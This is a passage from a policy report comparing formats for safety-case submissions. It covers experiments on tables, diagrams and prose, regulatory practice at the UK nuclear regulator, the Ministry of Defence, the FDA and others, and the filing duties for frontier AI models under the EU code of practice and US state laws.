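*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) reports that companies that adopt GSN find its main benefit is a better understanding of the safety argument across the project. This finding comes from adopters' experience, not a trial. Researchers have tested similar beliefs about diagrams, tables and text in experiments, mostly with students and security material. No published controlled trial appears to have used an AI safety case or working regulators.

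"Understanding" can also mean several things. A reviewer of the cyberattack case might find a fact, such as the result of 0 out of 40, or follow a dependency, such as both legs' reliance on the 14 March model. The reviewer might detect a flaw, such as that nobody tested the released model, or might only feel confident of having understood the case. Most of the experiments measured how well people found facts and followed short dependencies, and few measured how well they detected flaws.

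### Tables against diagrams

*Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2017) compared tables and diagrams as ways of presenting a security risk model. Such a model lists who might attack a system, which vulnerability they would use, what incident would follow, which asset it would harm, and what treatment would help. The table had one row for each path an attack could take. The diagram used CORAS, a notation that shows each threat or asset as an icon and connects the icons with arrows. CORAS's designers drew the diagrams and helped check that the tables contained the same information.

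In one study, 69 students in Italy and Brazil used either a table or a diagram to answer 12 questions about a healthcare network. In another, 83 master's students in Italy used both formats, one for the healthcare network and the other for an online bank. They had about 40 minutes for each and could look at the table or diagram throughout.

The questions used terms such as "vulnerability" and "unwanted incident", which were column headings in the table, while the diagram marked each type of item only with an icon. This might have given the table an unfair advantage, so Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi added a third format, a diagram with a text label on every shape, in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (2017). They recruited 61 professionals with an average of more than nine years' work experience. Twenty-one used the table, 20 the labelled diagram and 20 the icon diagram.

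All three studies measured *precision*, the share of a person's answers that were correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct answers that the person gave. For example, if a hacker can exploit five vulnerabilities and a reader lists four, of which three are right, the reader's precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5.

| Format | 69 students | 83 master's students | 61 professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
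| Table | Precision 0.86, recall 0.89 | Precision 0.92, recall 0.88 | Precision 0.92, recall 0.92 |
| Diagram with text labels | Not tested | Not tested | Precision 0.83, recall 0.77 |
| Diagram with icons | Precision 0.80, recall 0.73 | Precision 0.82, recall 0.68 | Precision 0.68, recall 0.62 |

The table did best in every study. Among the students, its lead was larger in recall than in precision, so people with diagrams mostly left out correct items rather than naming wrong ones. In the study of 83 people, those with diagrams missed about a third of the correct items, compared with an eighth for those with tables. Omissions may be the more serious mistake for a regulator, because nobody will ask about a dependency that isn't listed.

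Text labels in diagrams seem to help. Labunets and colleagues judged the labelled diagram close enough to the table in precision to count as equivalent, but the table had clearly better recall. The difference in recall between the labelled and icon diagrams could be due to chance after correcting for the comparison of three formats.

In the study of professionals, five of the 12 questions had wording errors in the versions for the two diagram groups, so the analysis excludes those five for everyone. But the diagram groups still had to work through the faulty questions, which may have left them with less time and confidence for the other seven. The reported completion rate was 19%, so the people who finished may have been unusually patient or interested.

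Attack paths resemble the dependencies in a safety case because readers of both have to work out what is connected to what. But the participants never had to judge whether the risk model was correct. They did only part of comprehension, the first of Kelly's four review steps.

### Why did tables do so well?

The result surprised the researchers, some of whom had invented a well-known graphical method. It also seemed to contradict *cognitive fit theory*, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991. Under this theory, people solve a problem better when the format of the information matches the task. Tables should suit looking up individual items, and graphs tracing relationships. Nearly all the questions were about relationships, so the diagram should have worked best.

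Labunets and colleagues argue that the theory is right, but that a table can also show simple relationships, because each row connects the items in it. In one of their examples, the reader has to find the most serious consequence that a cyber criminal can cause for the confidentiality of data. In the diagram, the reader follows arrows from the cyber criminal to one consequence, then has to follow another branch, through a different shape, to find a second. In the table, the reader finds the cyber criminal in four rows of one column and reads across each row. The table has more items to look up, but each one gives an answer directly.

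They also scored each question's difficulty by adding up the items it names, the relationships a reader has to trace, and any judgements, such as picking the highest value. One of the hardest questions for the professionals asked for the lowest consequence among the incidents that a hacker can cause and a certain treatment can mitigate. It scored 5, for two items, two relationships and one judgement. The simplest questions scored 2.

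Among the 69 students, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.94 on simple questions to 0.82 on complex ones for people with tables, and from 0.80 to 0.73 for people with diagrams, so the advantage of tables shrank from 0.14 to 0.09. In the study of 83, both scores fell by only 0.03 or 0.04. Among the professionals, the difference between simple and complex questions was small enough to be due to chance in every format.

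Labunets and colleagues expect the diagram to work better than the table once a question takes more than a few lookups to answer, unless the model is so large that both formats fail. They did not test this prediction, but questions about a safety case may well take more than a few lookups. Every attack path in their models had the same kinds of item in the same order, so a whole path fitted in one row, but an argument has no fixed depth. In a table with one row per claim, the path from the top claim of the cyberattack case to its shared assumption goes through at least two rows, and in a large case such a path might go through ten. An author could give every path its own row, but shared items would then appear many times, and a large case would have a huge number of paths.

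A table should still be good for tracing upward from an assumption to the claims that rest on it, because a reviewer could find those claims by filtering one column. If cognitive fit theory is right, a regulator might do best with a diagram or links for following an argument downward and a table for finding everything that uses a given test or assumption.

### Smaller studies of diagrams and text

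*An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found no clear difference in comprehension between sequence diagrams that marked attacks with icons and the same diagrams with text labels. Sequence diagrams show, in order, the messages that pass between parts of a system. The 16 participants were all computer science students or graduates, and eight saw each version. Their tasks ranged from counting altered messages to explaining how a hacker had caused an incident, which requires following a dependency. The average score was 17.1 out of 27 with icons and 17.9 with labels. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan concluded that the two versions were equally comprehensible, but a study with eight people in each group could easily miss a real difference.

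The icon group was faster, taking 860 seconds in total while the label group took 1,029, a saving of 16%. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan report a saving of 23% per task, but that figure is the average of how much *longer* the label group took on each task. The 16% figure is also uncertain, because the survey tool recorded only group averages. One person in the icon group left several answers blank, which may have shortened that group's average time.

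In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (De la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017), sixteen undergraduates in Madrid read extracts from two safety standards, one for aircraft software and one for railway software. Each student read one extract as text and the other as diagrams, and had to identify 11 requirements in each. Their average score, which combined precision and recall, was 17% higher with diagrams, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance (p = 0.096). Students in an earlier pilot were 24% less efficient with diagrams.

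The text seemed better at showing when a requirement applies, which is similar to the context in a safety case. De la Vara and colleagues suggest trying diagrams and tables together. Their study is about reading the rules a developer has to follow, so it doesn't show whether a diagram would help someone judge the developer's argument. No single study here compared prose, a table and a diagram of the same material, so the results can't be used to rank all three.

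Training may also affect the result. Labunets and colleagues summarise a study of business processes by Ottensooser and colleagues, which found that everybody understood the written descriptions well, but only students who already had a good knowledge of the notation understood the diagrams. A regulator that accepts GSN would have to train its reviewers in it, including specialists who read only one chapter of a case.

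### Reading an argument as a map

An *argument map* is a diagram of a claim with the reasons and objections beneath it, which makes it more like GSN than a risk model is. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three experiments that compared reading or making such maps with reading text, writing summaries and making outlines. Students who used maps remembered more of the argument immediately afterwards. Dwyer's thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, reports that students remembered more from reading a map than from reading text whatever the topic or setting, and with or without colour. Making an indented outline also improved immediate memory, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from the structure rather than the drawing.

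A regulator's reviewers keep the document open, so they have less need to memorise it. Remembering it could still help them notice that "the March checkpoint" in one chapter and "the pre-release model" in another are the same model, but they can remember an argument perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong.

Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004) studied a task closer to a reviewer's in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*. They asked people to evaluate the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each and to communicate them to others. They tested whether laying out the arguments in Toulmin's parts, such as claims and warrants, helped with this. It helped for only one of the articles. Participants found the structures hard to produce, and their structures for the same article differed greatly.

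This is a problem for any regulator that plans to accept ordinary prose and have its own staff draw the argument. Two competent reviewers might draw it differently, then think they disagree about whether the case is sound when they actually disagree about what it claims. If the developer supplies the structure, the reviewers at least start from the same one, though the developer may still find it hard to write, as the participants did.

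### Does notation change the argument people write?

The format may also affect a safety case before any regulator sees it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. Hobbs was concerned about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. His later paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), cites the experiment as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to this bias. His explanation is that an author using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe, and that the notation offers few ways to express doubt.

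This conclusion is modest and concerns only authors. It does not show that reviewers miss more flaws in GSN than in prose, and authors who write in prose can also set out to prove that a system is safe. But if Hobbs is right, a regulator could receive a clear diagram of a one-sided argument, and putting that argument in another format would not add the doubts the author never looked for.

Hobbs also reports that his company, BlackBerry QNX, prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 for its operating system, which is used in safety-critical products. Each case had two versions. QNX prepared the GSN version for outside auditors, who expected that format. It prepared the other, a *Bayesian belief network* (a diagram that attaches probabilities to claims), to convince its own safety engineers, so the auditors read a different argument from the one meant for the engineers.

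For the 2018 case, QNX kept GSN but added *eliminative argumentation*, in which authors record every reason they can think of to doubt the case and then try to rule each one out. This uncovered more than twenty problems that had gone unnoticed in the earlier cases, although those cases had satisfied the auditors. For example, QNX required programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. Engineers preparing earlier cases had asked whether programmers followed this rule. They were told yes, and a random audit supported this. In 2018, the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when programmers had not followed it. Some programmers replied that people did not always publish new results after revising a change during the review. They had worried about this for some time but had no good way to raise it.

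The QNX example had no comparison group, and any fresh look at the product might have found some of the problems. QNX also changed the questions its engineers asked much more than it changed the notation. The example therefore supports Hawkins, who thinks authors need a better process rather than new notation, at least as well as it supports Hobbs's suspicion of GSN. A regulator can ask the same kind of question about a case in any format. For example, it could ask an AI developer for every test in which the testers lacked full access to the model, instead of asking whether they always had it.

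### Liking a format and doing well with it

People often prefer diagrams even when they do no better with them. In *An experiment on comparing textual vs. visual industrial methods* (Labunets, Paci and colleagues, 2014), 29 master's students assessed the security of a smart electricity grid with CORAS, a visual method, and with a text-based method from air traffic management. They identified about as many threats and security controls with each method but rated CORAS more highly. Labunets and colleagues also report that, in a study of software requirements by Sharafi and colleagues, people were equally accurate with text and diagrams and took longer with diagrams, yet preferred them.

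The experiments on tables provide less evidence about confidence. In the accepted manuscript of the student studies, the average ratings for tables and diagrams are identical to two decimal places on all eight questions, which looks like a copying error. Professionals given tables found the questions easier to answer than professionals given diagrams did, but the diagram groups had the five faulty questions.

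A regulator that chooses a format by asking its staff which one they prefer could therefore choose wrongly. It would learn more by giving them a short safety case whose dependencies are already known and counting how many they find.

### Looking for flaws

Only a few of the experiments tested whether readers could detect mistakes. One, by Hoisl and colleagues, compared three formats for software test scenarios: near-ordinary language, a diagram, and a fully structured text notation. Part of the task was to find errors. According to Labunets and colleagues, people given the near-ordinary language version were faster and more accurate than the others. Hoisl and colleagues suggested that the diagram became hard to understand in complex scenarios and that the structured notation needed special training. Test scenarios are instructions, whereas safety cases are arguments, but the result is still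 a reason not to assume that more structure always makes errors easier to find.

A reviewer also has to think of dangers that the document leaves out. Stålhane and Sindre studied a similar task, identifying hazards, in a series of experiments that Labunets and colleagues also summarise. Written descriptions helped people identify more threats from users' behaviour, while sequence diagrams helped them identify more threats from the system's internal workings. An AI regulator worried about both misuse and failures inside a monitoring system might therefore want its reviewers to see the case in more than one format.

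Ought (2020), an organisation that studied how people could supervise AI reasoning, broke arguments into trees of claims and had judges assess them piece by piece, much as Rushby recommends for large safety cases. The judges could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. In the baseline condition, without the tree's lower levels, judges did no better than chance at telling true top claims from false ones. Ought described its analysis as exploratory and did not compare a tree with the same argument in prose.

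Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of GSN's value to a reviewer. In that test, one group of reviewers would get a safety case in GSN and another would get the same case in prose, with the same flaws planted in both, and researchers would count how many flaws each group found. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain that controlled studies of safety cases are so rare because few real cases are public, companies often can't share their data, there is little funding, and the work takes a lot of time. At least a few frontier AI safety cases have been published, including Google DeepMind's, and studies could start with those.

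Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also argue that researchers should test rival explanations of how safety cases work, not only whether they have an effect. For GSN, one explanation is that the drawing itself helps people see connections. Another is that the notation forces authors to state connections they would leave vague in prose. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a third group of reviewers a linked text argument that states exactly the same dependencies as the diagram. If this group found as many planted flaws as the GSN group, and more than the prose group, a regulator could require developers to state the dependencies in their arguments but let them choose whether to draw a diagram.

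## How do regulators of other industries control the form of submissions?

Regulators in older industries had to write filing rules without experimental evidence on how format affects checking. Some prescribe the sections of a submission, while others let the applicant choose the layout and then judge whether they can follow the argument. Their lessons come mostly from inspectors' experience and official reviews, which rarely measure how long checking took. These lessons concern reactors, weapons, medical products and buildings rather than AI.

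### Nuclear sites choose their own format

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence, but in its June 2026 guide it tells inspectors not to insist on a specific approach or notation. An operator may label its claims and build the document around them, or write ordinary chapters.

In 2014, ONR defined a safety case as "a logical and hierarchical set of documents" that describes the risks and the measures against them, as quoted in *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), an ONR talk to robotics researchers. ONR's 2026 guide defines it as a structured argument instead. This changes less than the new wording suggests, because the old definition also asked for the trail from claims to evidence, and ONR states that the new guide does not fundamentally change its standards. But an operator can no longer meet the opening words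 of the definition just by putting documents in a sensible order.

Most nuclear cases are still hierarchies of documents. An overall safety report at the top sets out the claims, the main arguments and hazards, and the remaining risk. It should make sense on its own and direct readers to the other documents. Reports on design, operation and maintenance come below it, followed by the test data, calculations and training records. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, describes a similar structure and adds that operators should write the case for their own organisation but allow for independent review.

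ONR controls the format indirectly. Licence condition 14 requires each operator to have written arrangements for producing its safety cases. According to ONR's current inspection guide, *LC 14*, those arrangements should specify the format, content and purpose of every safety document and name the people responsible for it. ONR can require an operator to submit the arrangements for approval, and the operator then can't change them without ONR's agreement. Submissions may therefore differ greatly between sites, but an inspector who knows one site should find its next submission familiar.

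### Rejecting a badly organised submission

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells ONR inspectors to check whether a submission is coherent, consistent, detailed enough and adequately structured before they start assessing it. The operator has to demonstrate safety, and a poorly presented submission fails to do that, so inspectors should not be too reluctant to reject one. They have to tell the operator the specific shortfalls. They should also remember who the intended readers are, since a document that puzzles an inspector may suit the engineers who use it.

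Inspectors rarely read a whole submission. They review the main claims and arguments broadly, then concentrate on areas that are important, new or uncertain. Dallas recommends "deep thin slice" sampling, in which the inspector examines a narrow topic in great detail, sometimes following several levels of references to find the technical basis of a claim. Weaknesses found in one slice often occur throughout the submission.

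In the cyberattack example, an inspector who followed a slice through the claim that the model lacks the skill would find that the developer never tested the released model. To find the same weakness in the argument about safeguards, the inspector would also have to trace upward from the March checkpoint. Sampling therefore works best when the document has links in both directions.

Dallas also tells inspectors to work out what a good submission should cover before they read much of the one they received. Inspectors who start with the operator's text tend to accept its scope and are less likely to notice what it leaves out. No format can replace this step, because a hazard the operator left out has no heading, identifier or link for an inspector to find.

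Another rule covers spoken assurances, which slide presentations depend on. An inspector may accept an operator's undocumented claim in a meeting in some circumstances, for example if it is a plain fact or the safety case would stand without it, and then records the claim and who made it. If the claim is central, the operator has to supply evidence, even if that means repeating the original work and recording it this time. A developer's remark that later training "should not have changed the results" would need evidence under this rule, because both legs of the cyberattack argument depend on it.

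### Why poor submissions still arrive

ONR expects operators to find presentation problems themselves. ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), an earlier inspection guide, says safety cases should be "right first time". If ONR finds a serious fault in a case that has passed all the operator's internal reviews, those reviews have failed, and the operator should fix the reviews as well as the document.

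ONR nevertheless reported that its assessments often found problems with clarity and accessibility that the operator should have caught. This may be because operators approve documents one at a time, so each can pass without anyone checking that they fit together. ONR suggested making someone responsible for the whole case, asking its users to test it, and providing "route maps" for managers and engineers.

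The nuclear industry has written its own guide, *Right First Time Safety Cases: How to write a usable safety case*, which the Safety Directors' Forum lists in *SDF Safety Case Forum (SCF)* as reissued in March 2020. The forum brings together nuclear operators, and ONR staff regularly attend its meetings. Its guides are advisory, although Dallas refers inspectors to this one.

Five years after that reissue, a government review, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), found that nuclear safety cases had become longer, more complex and more technical. It concluded that this consumed huge resources and made the cases harder for regulators to review. Projects also had to produce repetitive safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications for different authorities, often running to tens of thousands of pages.

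The review does not report how many hours inspectors spent or how many errors they missed. It relied on visits, workshops and written responses, and did not cite individual responses, partly so that people could speak openly. The government had also asked for reforms to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper. The review's account of the causes is still useful to an AI regulator, because no rule fixed the layout of the operators' long documents. Fingleton found that operators overcomplicated their work to avoid challenge, and that consultants who profited from complexity had little reason to simplify it.

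The threat of rejection may have made this worse. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the taskforce suggested that operators adopted costly, over-cautious measures because they wanted approval at the first attempt and feared the expense of reapplying. If an AI regulator returned safety cases without clearly explaining why, developers would probably add pages. They would have less reason to pad the rest of the case if the regulator told them which link or warrant was missing.

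Fingleton recommended that safety cases be shorter, simpler and usable in operators' daily work, and that regulators challenge added complexity. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives have committed to simplifying the structure of their cases, with new methods fully in place by mid-2027. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) then announced the June guide, which replaced two older ones. It is too early to know whether the reset will make cases quicker to check.

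### Military equipment: a case, a report and a scoring tool

The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which is the document most people read. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's guidance for equipment projects, describes the safety case as the whole argument with its body of evidence, which need not all be in one place. The report summarises that argument and the project's progress. Under the guidance, projects should issue a report at several points, including before user trials, production and entry into service.

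Project teams for large and complex systems must also use a Safety Case Maturity Tool to compare the report with a generic "ideal" case and identify gaps. They don't have to rewrite existing cases to match the ideal. The ministry can therefore compare cases for very different systems without requiring a single layout, although a team could still score well for including a section whose content is weak.

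ASEMS requires evidence that safety requirements derived from other requirements are traceable "to and from their source". If a project goes ahead with incomplete safety information, the guidance also requires officials to consider how users will learn of any temporary limits, how they will be enforced, and whether several limits might interact and make the system less safe.

### Fixed forms for medicines, buildings and drones

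The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribes much more of the layout. Companies file most applications for new drugs as an electronic Common Technical Document, which has five modules: administrative information, summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical studies. Reviewers can expect to find each kind of study in the same place in every application and can follow links between files.

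Since October 2023, the FDA has also required companies to submit most 510(k) applications on an interactive form called eSTAR. In a 510(k) application, a company argues that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The form lists the items to provide in order. FDA staff screen the completed form and put the application on hold if required content is missing.

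Neither format requires a company to write out its whole safety argument as connected claims. In 2014, the FDA separately recommended that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate, include such an argument, called a safety assurance case, in their applications. A company can therefore present its evidence in standard sections and use an explicit argument to explain what the evidence shows.

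In England, developers of high-rise housing have needed approval from the Building Safety Regulator before starting construction since October 2023. The target for a decision on a new building is 12 weeks, but many decisions in 2025 took far longer. The regulator blamed this partly on applications that lacked information or did not explain how the design met the building regulations. Developers complained about unclear guidance and slow handling. The Construction Leadership Council, an industry body, published guidance on preparing applications in July 2025. Because both sides contributed to the delays, we can't tell from the delays alone how much time better-organised documents would have saved.

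In April 2025, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority introduced a more structured method for assessing riskier drone flights. Operators score the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the combined score determines which safety objectives they must meet and how strong their evidence must be. This makes applications easier to compare, but the regulator and the industry must agree in advance on what makes a flight risky.

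### Finding an item and following the reasoning

These rules do two different jobs. Some help a reviewer locate a document, and others make the author explain why it matters.

| Rule | What it helps a reviewer do | What the reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA's fixed modules | Find a study in the expected place | Why the study is enough to support the conclusion |
| ONR's signposted top report | Get from a main claim to the reports beneath it | Whether two reports rely on the same assumption |
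| The ministry's two-way tracing | See what a changed requirement affects | Whether the requirement was right to begin with |
| ONR's expectation that a case identifies its key assumptions and how sensitive the result is to them | See which assumptions matter most | Whether the author missed any |
| The FDA's assurance case for infusion pumps | Follow the reasoning from hazards to evidence | Whether the reasoning is sound |

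The first three mainly help the regulator find and trace information, and it can check compliance quickly, sometimes with software. The last two expose more of the reasoning, but only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the author has followed them properly. A regulator short of specialists may be tempted to enforce only the first three and trust authors to follow the last two. The likely result is a case in which all the expected elements seem to be present but nothing shows how they fit together, which ONR lists as a symptom of a poor case.

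### How a template turns into box-ticking

Suppose an AI regulator's form has a box labelled "Justify the main assumptions". The first developer writes two careful pages, and the regulator approves the model. The next developer copies the headings and most of the wording because that submission was approved. Busy officials begin to check only that the box contains text, and after a few years the text has little to do with the model under review.

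In a passage that ONR reproduces for its inspectors, Haddon-Cave described military safety cases that were written only for compliance, in a repetitive and mechanical format that amounted to "no more than a secretarial exercise". Secretaries at outside consultancies had prepared some of them. Audits tended to miss this because they looked at process rather than substance.

ONR also reprints a list of traps by Tim Kelly, who wrote the four-step review procedure. One is the routine safety case that gives a lot of detail but no compelling argument. Another is an approximation to the truth, such as a GSN diagram which claims that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" but cites a hazard log that doesn't fully support the claim. Kelly also warned that colourful, hyperlinked diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident. Any format, even one designed to expose reasoning,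 can therefore become a template.

An example from ONR's 2018 talk shows how a complete entry can omit the reasoning an inspector needs. A crane removes radioactive waste from an old silo, where hydrogen could build up and ignite. The operator has three protections: natural ventilation, argon injection, and a limit on how deep the crane's grab can dig. Under the claim that there are enough layers of protection, the example states that the three exist and are independent. ONR had simplified the example for teaching, but a real operator could also enter "3" in a form's field for "number of independent protections" without explaining further. The inspector needs to know why the protections are independent, for instance whether one power failure could stop both the argon and the grab limiter.

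A language model can now write plausible text for every box in a template. In its 2026 guide, ONR expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to draft a safety case, compile its arguments or carry out safety analysis. Inspectors can use this disclosure to decide where to look harder, but it doesn't establish that anyone at the company understands the argument.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

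Standard forms work best where people already agree on what counts as good evidence. In the silo example, ONR grades each protection by its importance. A Class 1 system should fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 times when needed, and a Class 3 system between once in 10 and once in 100. From the class entered on a form, an inspector can therefore see both how reliable the protection should be and how rigorous its design and testing should be.

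An entry such as "cyber evaluation: passed" conveys much less. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, explains that testing AI systems is limited because developers often do not specify the expected behaviour and the decision process is opaque. The study covers AI in nuclear facilities, but general-purpose models have the same problems. Until there are accepted test methods, an AI regulator should ask for the warrant beside every important result. It could safely standardise identifiers, model versions, dates, links and the index now, because these don't depend on agreement about the science.

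The nuclear timetable would be too slow for AI. Nuclear operators normally fully review each facility's safety case every ten years. In ONR's illustrative schedule, the operator receives ONR's findings about nine months after submitting a review, and ONR makes its decision about three months after that. An AI developer might have changed its model many times by then, so the decision would apply to a version no longer in use.

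ONR's rules on changes are more useful. Operators should have arrangements that show how a new or revised safety case affects every other relevant case, and they may spread their ten-year review across a rolling programme of smaller reviews. The Ministry of Defence lets one report cover several minor variants of a system, with appendices or tables that show what applies to each. An AI developer could similarly file one full case for a family of models, then a short notice for each update that lists the changes, the claims they affect, and the reason for leaving each of the other claims unchanged. The regulator could then examine a supposedly unaffected claim in depth.

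This would work only if each notice covered a fixed version. Adelard points out that the developer of a system that keeps learning during use would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. The regulator and the developer would first have to agree on how far such a system may change before its safety case stops applying.

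## What form do AI laws and codes require?

AI developers have even more freedom over format than nuclear operators. None of the main AI laws requires a document called a safety case. The European Union comes closest, because its code of practice calls for developers to justify their conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable and to state when that justification would fail. California, New York and Illinois rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and the UK has no law on frontier AI safety. No regime requires a developer to link each claim to its evidence. The rules are so new that there is hardly any evidence of how well officials can check what they receive.

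### The EU's Model Reports

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

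A company that signs the code files two main documents with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The *framework* describes how the company manages risk across all its models, including the measurable tiers it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The *Model Report* covers one model, and the company must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market.

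| What a Model Report must contain | How a reviewer could use it |
|---|---|
| A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins | To find the top claim and the main reasons for it |
| Foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold | To find the defeaters and assumptions that the developer recognises |
| A description of each version on the market, including differences in risks and safeguards | To compare the released versions with the tested ones |
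| All relevant evaluation results, with the methods, the scoring and the effort to draw out the model's abilities | To judge whether the tests support the claims |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | To compare the raw record with the developer's description |
| Any available reports from outside evaluators, and the reason for choosing them | To look for evidence against the claims |

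The first two items are the core of a safety case, and a developer could meet both by filing a good one. But the code does not specify how to set out the argument, so the justification can be a linked argument, a diagram or ten pages of prose, and the test results can be in a separate chapter under different names. For the report's contents, the code mentions hyperlinks only as one way to supply the outside reports and the description of how the model should behave.

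In the cyberattack example, a developer could write that the risk is acceptable because the model lacks the skill and the safeguards stop misuse. It could name a new technique for getting past the safeguards as a condition that would undo this conclusion, and would then list the 0 of 40 and 600 of 600 results in a later chapter. The developer could satisfy the headings this way without stating that both results depend on the released model behaving like the 14 March model.

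The code requires developers to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, but this duty doesn't cover assumptions about the tests. The AI Office could argue that a broader duty does, since developers must also provide any information relevant to understanding their results. It could also point to the safety margin, which must allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability and for improvements made after testing. But an official would have to suspect the problem before making either argument.

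The code's glossary makes this harder. "Model" can mean one or more versions, depending on the context. It generally means all the versions that together create the risk, or a single version when models are being compared. This flexibility suits a law that has to cover many situations, but in a safety argument it can hide a switch from the tested version to the released one.

### How much can five samples show?

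Of the code's requirements, the random samples help most directly with auditing evidence, because the developer can't choose the most flattering transcripts. But a sample of five is small enough to miss problems. Suppose a software tool that the model needed crashed during 8 of the 40 intrusion tasks, so its failures on those tasks aren't evidence about its skill. Five tasks drawn at random would include at least one of the eight about 69% of the time. If the tool crashed in only two tasks, the chance would fall to about 24%.

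The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and with forty tasks it could reasonably ask for all of them. Larger samples would be most useful for the tests that the argument depends on most. The code does not require developers to identify those tests, so officials have to work out which they are from the justification.

### Timing and updates

The AI Office does not license models, and each developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The code requires the Model Report only by the time of release, so most of the checking will happen while people are already using the model.

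If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days. It must immediately file an interim report with the justification, the conditions that would invalidate it, and any material changes to the wider risks. The interim report can leave out the evaluation results and the description of the safeguards, so officials may be unable to test the justification until the full report arrives.

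The rules on updates suit AI better than the ten-year nuclear cycle does. A developer must revise the report if one of its listed conditions occurs, if the model's abilities change materially, or if new research undermines its tests. If the developer deliberately makes a change that requires a revision, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming it. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

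Each update includes a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report changed. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to record which claims they considered and left unchanged, and why, but the changelog does not have to include this.

Some of the evidence stays with the developer, which must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release and hand them over on request. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions about risk, but it need not gather those records in one place until the AI Office asks. The office may therefore receive an account that the developer put together months after the decision.

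### Forms, filing and enforcement

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tell companies to submit frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports through the official filing portal, EU SEND, which protects confidentiality and confirms who sent each file. Companies that have not signed the code use the portal to report how they intend to comply with the Act. The Commission's filing page does not mention a template for Model Reports.

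The Commission has forms for other documents, but none for a developer to explain why an accident is unlikely. The law firm Sidley's copy of the Commission's code page describes a Model Documentation Form for the separate duty of transparency. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) announces a form for incident reports, which the Commission published in PDF and Word. Under the code, the first report is due within two days of the company learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report describes the chain of events, and the company adds a root cause analysis later.

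The Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office's three main tools are demanding documents under Article 91 of the Act, running its own evaluations under Article 92 and requesting corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Separate rules for certain high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*).

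The AI Office used the first of these tools quickly. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler did not find the requests simple, although each was titled "Simple request for information".

These powers can make up for a poorly organised report. In the cyberattack example, officials could demand the full test logs, then run a sample of the forty tasks on the released model. That would test the shared assumption directly, which a better document could not do. But officials can't rerun every test for every model, so they need a clear argument to choose the right ones.

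### Three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

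SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website that describes how it sets danger thresholds, assesses its models and applies safeguards. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

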